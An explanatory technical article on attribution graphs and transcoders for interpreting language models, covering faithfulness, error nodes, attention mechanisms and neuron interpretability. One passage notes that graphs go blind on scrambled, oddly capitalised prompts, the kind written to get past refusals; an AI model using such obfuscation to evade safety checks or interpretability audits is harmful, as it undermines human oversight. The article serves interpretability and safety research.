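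They therefore looked for signs of the same problem in real models. On GPT-2 small, they trained a CLT and a matching set of PLTs with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. They also computed graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts and added up the positive direct edges to the most probable token. Nearly all of the total came from the first two layers with a CLT, whereas all layers contributed comparable amounts with PLTs.

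Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT might also produce them. If a model repeats the same information at many layers, a CLT should represent it once, early on, and have fewer features later. These counts therefore can't distinguish real repetition from a skipped step.

The PLT and CLT graphs suggest different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT License, a standard free software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains one group of features that promotes "sell" and related words, and another that is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the model combines its ordinary grammar with a small amount of memorized information. In the CLT graph, the important features connect mainly to the first two layers, which suggests pure recitation.

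The team tested whether the verb-list features are specific to the license. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers multiplied the features by −0.7, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a license they had made up. The CLT had no counterpart to these features.

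This is good evidence that the model can use a direction that the CLT misses. It is weaker evidence about why the CLT misses it, since the CLT may have failed to learn this feature. It also doesn't settle how the model recites the license, because nobody knows the true mechanism. The researchers allow that the model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the PLTs would show intermediate steps that the model doesn't perform.

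### Replies and possible repairs

Some readers questioned whether the toy result matters. They argued that a single layer could compute the same function, so a CLT that finds an equivalent one-step solution has arguably done its job. Lange, who proposed the research question, replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction. Someone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it needs to know how many steps the model took.

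Another critic cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT makes more errors than the PLTs. Lange agreed that this would be informative but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two programs can give the same correct answer for every pair of numbers they multiply, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

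The disagreement is partly about what the graphs are for. A developer who wants to predict where a model will fail can accept an unfaithful graph if its predictions are correct. A safety auditor may need to know the steps themselves, such as whether the model considered the user's expected answer before giving its own. A graph that left out that step would be inadequate for the audit even if it predicted every output.

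The critics also objected that the license example might only show that one CLT happened to miss one feature. Lange answered that the loss function encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, so such gaps should be common, but supporting that claim would take many more examples.

The team proposed several changes to training but had not tested them systematically:

- Add up the decoder norms of the separate layers, so that writing at $N$ layers costs about $N$ times as much instead of $\sqrt{N}$ times.
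- Let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers and a limit of five, this would also make the CLT much smaller.
- Penalize large differences between layers in the number of active features.
- Reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer.

They thought the first was the most promising. Someone who tried it informally on Qwen3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the sparsity penalty harder to tune. Limiting how many layers ahead features can write would rule out the longest jumps, but a CLT could still skip steps within that limit.

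Olah suggests a different repair, which compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their inputs. The table of these responses is called the Jacobian. In the two-input example from the start of this section, the Jacobians at the inputs 1, 1 are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

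The outputs are identical, but the Jacobians reveal that the transcoder makes each output depend on both inputs. Computing full Jacobians during training would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and penalizes the difference:

$$\|J_{\text{layer}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|_2^2$$

In his toy model, this penalty removed the memorized data point, although the features for its three inputs remained slightly distorted. The penalty might also expose skipped steps, such as the one in the Boolean network, where the second layer responds to the comparisons but the CLT's estimate of that layer doesn't. But a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights and are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because superposition gives the true Jacobian many small entries unrelated to the active concepts.

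Switching to PLTs would prevent features from skipping layers, but PLTs can be unfaithful too. The memorized data point appeared in a transcoder for a single layer, and PLTs did not do clearly better in Anthropic's perturbation tests. A practical check, for models that have both kinds of transcoder, is to compute a graph with each and investigate where the graphs disagree. A researcher can do this by removing what one layer passes to the next and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. If the later layer only repeats the information, the behavior should survive.

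### Checks against known answers

The strongest test of a graph would be to compare it with a mechanism already known in a real language model, but there are few to choose from. An example is the one GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly explained in 2023 by studying neurons. In a prompt about a war that began in 1711, certain MLP neurons lower the logits of end years below 11 and raise those above it, and their effects change with the start year. Dunefsky and colleagues later reanalyzed this circuit with transcoders, and Goodfire did so with a CLT.

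Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and computed a graph for the single prompt about 1711. It selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most probable tokens. It then varied the first year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promotes every possible end year. If the CLT had recovered the known mechanism, its features should have shifted with the first year as the neurons do.

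One of the most influential features, in layer 8, would promote 62 as the end year even for a war that began in 1790. Another affects the output only when the start year ends in 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 by influence promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

The CLT found its features without the elaborate experiments of the original study. But someone who knew only these features would describe the computation as a set of special cases and rough preferences, not as comparing two numbers. The feature for exactly 11 resembles the memorized data point in Olah's toy model. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues likewise think the narrowness probably results from how sparse transcoders are rewarded.

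The comparison is somewhat unfair to the CLT. Hanna and colleagues combined evidence from many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, which favors features that suit that prompt's year, 1711. Many narrow features might together behave like the neurons. Goodfire also measured each feature in isolation, and for several features the result did not match the texts that activate them most. For example, the feature limited to 11 in the calculation is active before small numbers in all sorts of texts. The neuron-based account is also incomplete, so a difference from it does not always count against the CLT.

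When there is no known mechanism to check a graph against, researchers can make a known change to the model instead. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, a technique that slightly alters the weights of several layers. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They computed graphs before and after each edit with the same CLT, which had been trained on the unedited model. They knew which fact had changed, but not which circuit the model uses for it.

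In 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. It hardly changed on prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as another place in Paris. This is partly reassuring, because when the model's computation changed, the part the CLT could no longer explain showed up in the error nodes. But completeness fell by only about 0.06, so a user who checked only that score could easily miss the problem. Training the CLT further on the edited model, with general text from Wikipedia, did not restore the replacement score.

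The graphs also changed much more than the fact did. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the feature nodes in the new graph counted as newly active. The share fell to 14% when Friedman and Song ignored changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts. Without this baseline, comparing the two graphs would suggest that almost the entire circuit was new.

To test the remaining differences, they went back to the unedited model and changed the features that had appeared or disappeared. On 24 edits, they compared the top 5% of these features with equally many chosen by influence alone:

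| Aim of the intervention | Features chosen by the edit | Features chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the logit of the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Lower the logit of the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |

The features chosen by either method had much larger effects than random features. For the old answer, influence in an ordinary graph identified effective features as well as the edit did, which supports its use as a measure of importance. Among features that passed the baseline, influence did better than the edit on the old answer (−35.3 against −24.8) but still did worse on the new one.

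Friedman and Song took the result for each set of features at the strength and layer range that worked best for it, so the comparison between sets is more informative than the size of the effects. A drop of 42 logits suggests that these interventions push the model well outside its normal range. The edits may also store a fact differently than ordinary training does. If so, a CLT's failure to explain the edited answer is weak evidence of how faithfully it explains facts the model learned from text.

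## How much of the computation do the graphs leave out?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is an impression, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely. They don't report how many prompts they tried or what they counted as satisfying. They also picked the prompts themselves, so the rate on a random sample of users' questions could be quite different.

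The estimate is of how many prompts the graphs work for, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation they leave out. The researchers say that even where a graph worked, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate, and the closest later figures measure other things. For example, Patel and colleagues measured the high success rate of their automatic labels on questions about capitals, a task on which the method was known to work.

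*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026) examines failures on real benchmarks rather than chosen examples. It uses a different attribution method, which traces why a model gave an incorrect token a higher logit than the correct one. The results were informative in some cases, but the paper calls the method "not universally applicable". Lindsey and colleagues describe the same pattern, though the study's results are not evidence about transcoder graphs in particular.

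### What the scores measure

Completeness and the replacement score put numbers on one kind of gap, the part of the computation that comes from error nodes. Completeness looks at each node's direct inputs, and the replacement score at whole paths from the prompt to the output. The first two rows below are for the "telephone" prompt on the 18-layer research model, and the third gives the approximate scores that Draye and colleagues report for their open-source library:

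| Model | Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model | PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | 0.95 | 0.8 |

In the first two rows, the replacement scores differ far more than the completeness scores because errors multiply along a path, and PLT paths are longer. If features or tokens supply a share $c$ of the input at each of $n$ steps, a share $c^n$ of the output leads back to the prompt. The scores fit this formula with the following path lengths:

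$$0.80^{2.2} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.78^{4.0} \approx 0.37$$

These lengths are close to the averages of 2.3 and 3.7 that Ameisen and colleagues give for another prompt, so longer paths could explain most of the difference. The calculation is rough because real paths vary in length and some nodes have larger errors than others.

The completeness score is relevant to a researcher who wants to know what activated one particular feature, and the replacement score to one who wants to trace an answer back to the prompt. By the replacement score, 39% of the influence on "telephone" in the CLT graph starts at an error node.

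"Telephone" is one of the team's hand-picked prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs more broadly, on 260 passages from the Pile. They kept the sample small because each graph takes a lot of computation. They plot the average scores but don't give the numbers. Scores improved most with the move from PLTs to CLTs. Adding features also produced large gains, though with diminishing returns.

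Scores depend partly on the model, the prompts and the number of active features, so they are most useful for comparing transcoders on the same model and prompts. The higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama don't mean that open-source transcoders are better than Anthropic's. Draye and colleagues' CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, whereas Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of only 11.5%.

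Neither score counts everything that a graph leaves out. The local replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original model and treats them as constants, which produce no error nodes. So a graph could have perfect scores and still lack the step that determined the answer.

### When attention decides the answer

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" at the earlier token to the output and to features that promote "Sally". It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

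Older methods could explain this in small models. Elhage and colleagues studied the mechanism, called induction, in two-layer models that have only attention layers. An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the token that followed it last time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs might be seen as "a kind of regression" on this point.

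The missing step is harder to guess in the next example. A user asks what year World War II ended and offers three answers: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". This explains how the model outputs the letter once it has selected the second option, but not how it selected 1945, which is the interesting question.

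The researchers investigated further and found three features that are active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspected that attention heads use them to find the right option, but they did not get this idea from the graph and could not use the graph to test it.

Ameisen and colleagues say the same gap made the graphs essentially useless for many of the prompts they tried, and that they chose case studies in which attention was not central.

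### How an attention score splits into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill in the missing step. It starts from the score that an attention head gives to a pair of tokens. The query token is the one that receives information, and the key token is the one it may come from. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are their residual streams, the score is

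$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of trained weights. A higher score makes the head attend more to the key token.

The researchers then write each stream as a sum of features. They use sparse autoencoders for this, which reconstruct the stream as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is a constant offset (the bias) and $e$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into one term for each pair of features:

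$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

Suppose a query feature has an activation of 2 and two key features have activations of 3 and 1. If the factors in parentheses are 0.5 and −1, the first pair contributes $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ and the second contributes $2 \times 1 \times (-1) = -2$. The score is then 1, and a researcher can see that the first pair raised the head's score for this token and the second lowered it. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size.

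A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, but an edge in an ordinary attribution graph adds up every route between two features. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with ten heads per layer, a vector can pass through any of the ten or stay at its token at each layer, so there are $11^5 = 161{,}051$ possible routes across five layers.

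To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues build the whole graph from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, one for each layer. Every edge then spans a single layer and passes through at most one head at a time. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\; \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and the last factor is how strongly it attends from the target's position $p_t$ to the source's position $p_s$. Researchers can now pick an edge, look up the heads that carry it, and then look up the pairs of features that made those heads attend.

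### What the repair revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that carry the name attend to names in general and, more specifically, to features that mark the name of an aunt or uncle. The "Sally" token has such a feature because earlier heads copied information to it from "Aunt". These earlier heads respond when the query token is a first name and the key token is a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

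The researchers tested the first step by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature only from the attention scores of the heads that carry the name. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so. Experiments on ordinary graphs freeze all attention patterns, so they would miss such compensation.

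One head can attend for several reasons at once, as an example with a longer name shows. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query token combine with features for the word after "Mary" at the key token, and separately, aunt-or-uncle features at both tokens combine. The researchers found no strong contributions from mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature.

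On the multiple-choice question, the results supported the earlier guess. The heads generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features because of the constant offset on the query side, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer as expected.

The method also helped explain how the model produces antonyms. Ordinary graphs contain an edge from "small" to "large" but do not explain why the model reverses the meaning. A limited set of attention heads carries that edge, and features for "opposite" at the query token help determine where those heads attend. When the researchers suppressed these features in the French prompt, the prediction of "grand" weakened, and Haiku began to predict synonyms of "petit" such as "faible". Suppressing adjective features at the key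 token had a similar but smaller effect.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and compare this with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, features at "banana" activate a judgment that the property is plausible when the color is yellow, and that the statement is discordant when it is red. These features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite judgments.

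One set of heads attends to "banana" and carries the information when the color fits, and another set does so when it does not. Pairing banana with yellow raises the first set's attention scores and lowers the second's, while pairing banana with red does the opposite. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary graph adds all heads together, so it could not have shown this mechanism.

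The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" to 18 + 6 = 23, and again the researchers found no clear sign that it first computes the sum. A feature for numbers that are 5 apart combines with the "5" or the "6" in the question, and the two sets of heads respond in opposite ways. It is not yet known what else these heads can check.

### What the repair costs

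When sparse autoencoders replace transcoders, the effects between features are no longer linear, because paths run through the original MLP neurons again. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to avoid this problem.

Kamath and colleagues first tried two designs that keep the transcoders. One adds sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, and the other replaces the attention layers with a new kind of transcoder that moves information between tokens. In both designs, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The researchers therefore gave up linear steps to get smaller errors.

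The number of terms is another difficulty. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, a single head's score for that pair of tokens has 10,000 feature terms. The researchers can sort the terms by size, but many of them may contribute, as in the "Mary Sue" example.

The terms also explain a score rather than the attention itself. A head divides its attention among all the tokens it can see by comparing their scores:

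$$\text{attention}_{qk} = \frac{\exp(s_{qk})}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{qj})}$$

If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention, the same share it would get with scores of 1 and −1. A head may therefore attend to "Sally" because something lowered the scores of the other words. The method computes those negative terms, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

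The graphs can also leave out information about word order. Many models encode a token's position in the attention calculation rather than in the residual stream, where the features are. If a text mentions several aunts, position presumably helps select the most recent one, but Kamath and colleagues leave this open.

### Making attention itself sparse

Other researchers replace the attention layers with units that are easier to read, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces a replacement called Lorsa, in which only a few of many small attention heads are active at a time. Lorsa and transcoders together gave a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model, including the pairs of features that determine where the heads attend. The model was too simple to do anything more interesting, so the result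 doesn't show whether the method works on more complex behavior.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia used the same general approach to add graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, a much more capable model. These graphs show that the approach works beyond toy models, but Qwen3-1.7B is still small compared with Haiku or its successors.

Another approach is to change the model instead of imitating it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few tokens and most attention components have no effect. It then compares this sparse model with ordinary GPT-2, using CLTs that reached replacement scores above 0.8 on both. On ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence that passes through attention.

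Retraining the model makes attention much easier to inspect, but the graphs then explain the retrained model rather than the original. A developer could retrain a model before release, so that the version it studies is the one it releases. For an existing model, the graphs would help only if the original and retrained versions reach their answers in the same way, which a short comparison on simple tasks can't establish.

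### When the explanation ends in an error node

Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the "correct answer" feature for 1945 came about in the multiple-choice question. The graph suggested that features for 1945 combine with the question's features for the end of the war. But the inputs from other tokens led to error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the mechanism further.

In a more troubling case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with random capitals and scrambled letters, for a program that searches for passwords. Haiku refused. The refusal features are active at the start of the response, but nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't see what activated those features.

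The team was not surprised, because a CLT learns from ordinary text and is likely to reconstruct unusual text poorly. This limitation is a problem for safety work because people trying to get around a refusal deliberately write unusual prompts.

Errors also vary from layer to layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured how much of the variance in each MLP output remained unexplained. With ten active features in every layer, the unexplained share was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Lindsey and colleagues typically find Haiku's more abstract features in the middle layers, so if Haiku's errors follow a similar pattern, its graphs are least complete there.

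Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce the error in the middle layers by sharing 360 active features per token among all layers, with no fixed number for each layer. Layer 16 then had about 14 per token and the last layer fewer than one. This improved 27 of the 36 layers and gave more complete graphs, but in layers 15 to 19 it reduced the unexplained share by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, a small part of the error. More features also reduce the error, but each increase helps less than the one before, as the tests on the 18-layer model showed.

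*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes evidence that such errors are not mostly noise. The evidence comes from an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, which builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance on the task broke down. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness score of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. That score doesn't carry over to attribution graphs, because Anthropic's method is different, but the results show that an interpretable circuit can depend heavily on computation that its features don't capture.

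Some of what the graphs miss never appears as an error node. Ameisen and colleagues note that their descriptions of features are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active and how strongly. Such a feature counts as fully explained in the graph, even though the reader knows only roughly what it does.

### Features that did not become active

An attribution graph has nodes only for active features, so it omits features that were suppressed, even when the suppression explains the model's answer. Suppose a feature would have had a preactivation of 2.0, but a second feature contributes −2.5. The total is −0.5, so JumpReLU sets the first feature to zero and it gets no node. The graph therefore also omits the −2.5 edge, which may have decided the answer.

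For example, Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport because features for known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. A graph for "Basketball" doesn't show that the model would otherwise have refused to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found the suppression by comparing two prompts. The "can't answer" features are active on the question about the unknown Michael Batkin, so they appear in its graph. On the Jordan question, the same features are inactive or only weakly active, and as a group they have about 10% of their activation on the Batkin prompt. When the researchers traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan question, the graph showed negative edges from features for Jordan and for known answers.

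Comparing two prompts works if a researcher can think of a second one that is similar but leads to a different response. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in many future studies. But choosing the second prompt already requires an idea of what might have happened instead, which weakens the main advantage of attribution graphs, that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of. Testing every inactive feature is impractical because there are tens of millions. The team raises the possibility of switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active.

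Studying many prompts together doesn't solve the problem either. The global weights between features, which don't depend on a prompt, include many large connections between features that are never active together and so never affect each other in practice. To filter these out, the researchers multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active at the same time:

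$$V_{ij}^{\text{filtered}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from becoming active, the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero and so is the filtered weight. The filter therefore removes the strongest cases of suppression along with the irrelevant connections.

### One graph for each token

Each graph explains one output token, but language models write answers of thousands of tokens. The case studies avoid this problem by choosing a token that seems to contain the decision, such as the "I" that begins a refusal. A long argument or a computer program may have no such token.

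The graph for a late token is also very large. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 2,000-token text has 470,000 feature nodes. Hanna and Ameisen traced only the 7,500 most influential features of each graph, circuit-tracer's default limit, partly because the others are unlikely to matter. At the same average, that limit would cover every feature in a ten-token prompt but only 1.6% of those in a 2,000-token text, and it is unclear whether the rest could still be ignored.

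Reading the graphs takes longer than computing them. Even at one hour per graph, a researcher would need about half a year of full-time work to read the graphs for a 1,000-token answer, not counting the experiments to confirm each explanation.

The scores can also be misleading for long texts. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and the graph treats it like any word of the prompt. If a model writes a wrong intermediate result and then builds on it, a graph for the conclusion can lead back to that result and stop there. The replacement score counts this path as fully explained, although the graph leaves out the earlier computation that produced the mistake.

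Der and colleagues shorten the graphs for conversations by averaging features over each turn. They tested this on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and the completeness and replacement scores both rose with length, though longer conversations are unlikely to be easier to explain. The researchers suggest that the computation may be spread over more features, or that the words themselves may account for a smaller share of the influence, but they have not tested either explanation.

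*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes one graph for each step of a written chain of thought. It looks for structural properties that distinguish correct steps from faulty ones, rather than trying to interpret the graphs. This avoids hours of human work but doesn't by itself explain how the model arrived at a step.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses "attribution graph" to mean a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the answer rather than features. These graphs trace influence from the prompt through the intermediate text to the conclusion, so they could show that a conclusion depended on a particular earlier line, but not what the model computed between the two.

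## Are trained features the right units, or would neurons do?

Error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the MLP layers it replaces. A graph made of the model's own neurons would not need them. Researchers turned to trained features because many neurons looked polysemantic, but several 2026 studies suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field believed.

### The comparison of 2025

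Ameisen and colleagues compared both kinds of transcoder with neurons. Using every neuron would reproduce the MLP layers perfectly but leave far too many units to read, so the team made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a chosen threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, activations of 0.2 and 0.4 would become zero, while an activation of 1.3 would stay at 1.3. A higher threshold leaves fewer neurons, and these are easier to interpret because a neuron's strongest activations tend to be its clearest. But the layer's output then loses whatever the zeroed neurons would have added.

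The team tried a range of thresholds, and neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder even at the thresholds that gave the best compromise. CLTs did better than PLTs, both at reconstructing the MLP outputs and on the readability tests. To compare whole graphs, the team set the threshold where neurons were about as readable as the features of the smallest transcoders.

This is good evidence against choosing neurons by how active they are, but weaker evidence against using neurons in general. A neuron can be strongly active without affecting the answer. A minimum activation threshold also excludes strongly negative activations, which neurons in many recent models can have. Ameisen and colleagues say the rest of their method works with neurons and can still produce useful insights.

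### When one concept becomes many features

Trained features have their own problem, feature splitting. A larger dictionary may have several narrower features for a concept that a small dictionary covers with one. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Someone comparing the twelve graphs node by node might conclude that the model has several mechanisms for producing "during", when the transcoder may have split one mechanism into several features.

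When a concept is split across several features, researchers group those features by hand into a supernode, but another researcher could group them differently and get a different circuit. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but they also tend to split concepts further, which leaves more features to group.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point to a related fault called absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature for words that start with D might be inactive on "Digital" because the feature for that word already conveys its first letter. If "Digital" is the word in the prompt, the label "starts with D" would wrongly imply that the general feature is active there.

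### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford asked whether a circuit of neurons has to be larger than a circuit of features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The test has four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of examples for finding the circuit and 40 for checking it.

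To check a circuit $C$, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured $m$, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all neurons set to their averages. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged the circuit and left the rest alone. The preference for the correct form should then disappear.

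Circuits of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers counted the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes. Equally faithful circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier studies found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they measured the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Each entry mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better method of ranking neurons, which freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, as the local replacement model does, and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten.

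These results are compatible with the 2025 comparison, because Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on one particular choice rather than by their activation. They also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not CLTs. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The team therefore repeated the study of cities and state capitals on the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

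### One main job per neuron?

Cammarata makes the boldest claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his essay of 15 October 2026. He works at Goodfire and coauthored *Zoom In*, which made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

His main figure for language models counts "poles" rather than neurons. Many recent models calculate a neuron's activation $a$ by multiplying two readings of the residual stream $x$:

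$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. If the first factor is 2, a second factor of 1.5 gives an activation $a$ of 3, and a second factor of −1.5 gives −3. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the stream, so at −3 it adds the exact opposite of what it adds at 3. The two signs can therefore have different meanings, and each is one pole of the neuron.

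Cammarata reports preliminary audits that sorted poles in Qwen3-32B by how many functions each seems to have. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, often with related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says the exact figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

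Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things only because the tool used to evaluate them considered the preceding text but not what came next. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to activate in unrelated contexts, but in many of those the next word was "boat". Lin had found the same weakness in automatic labels for transcoder features.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a neuron has one job or several. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and treats the result as one job with offshoots. A reader who saw only the finished neuron's examples might reasonably count two jobs.

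Looking at a neuron's output can resolve some of these cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. On both prompts it promotes "John", which the automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention. In the paper's sample, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or less.

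### Why 90% is not a jump from 2%

In 2023, OpenAI's automated labeling project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. That same year, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The blog thezvi points out that the new estimate is not directly comparable with the 1.7%. The older figure is the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model, that an automatic explanation described well, while the new one counts poles with one main job.

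Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata took a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of them, compared with the earlier figure of 1.7% for the same model. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Better tools could explain it, but so could a looser standard for what counts as one main meaning.

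IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the standard for a single meaning too loose and still considers several of the examples polysemantic. Hindustan Times adds that he also worries about completeness, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could have a dangerous role in combination with another. The completeness objection applies equally to transcoder features, since a label describes one unit and not what the model does with several.

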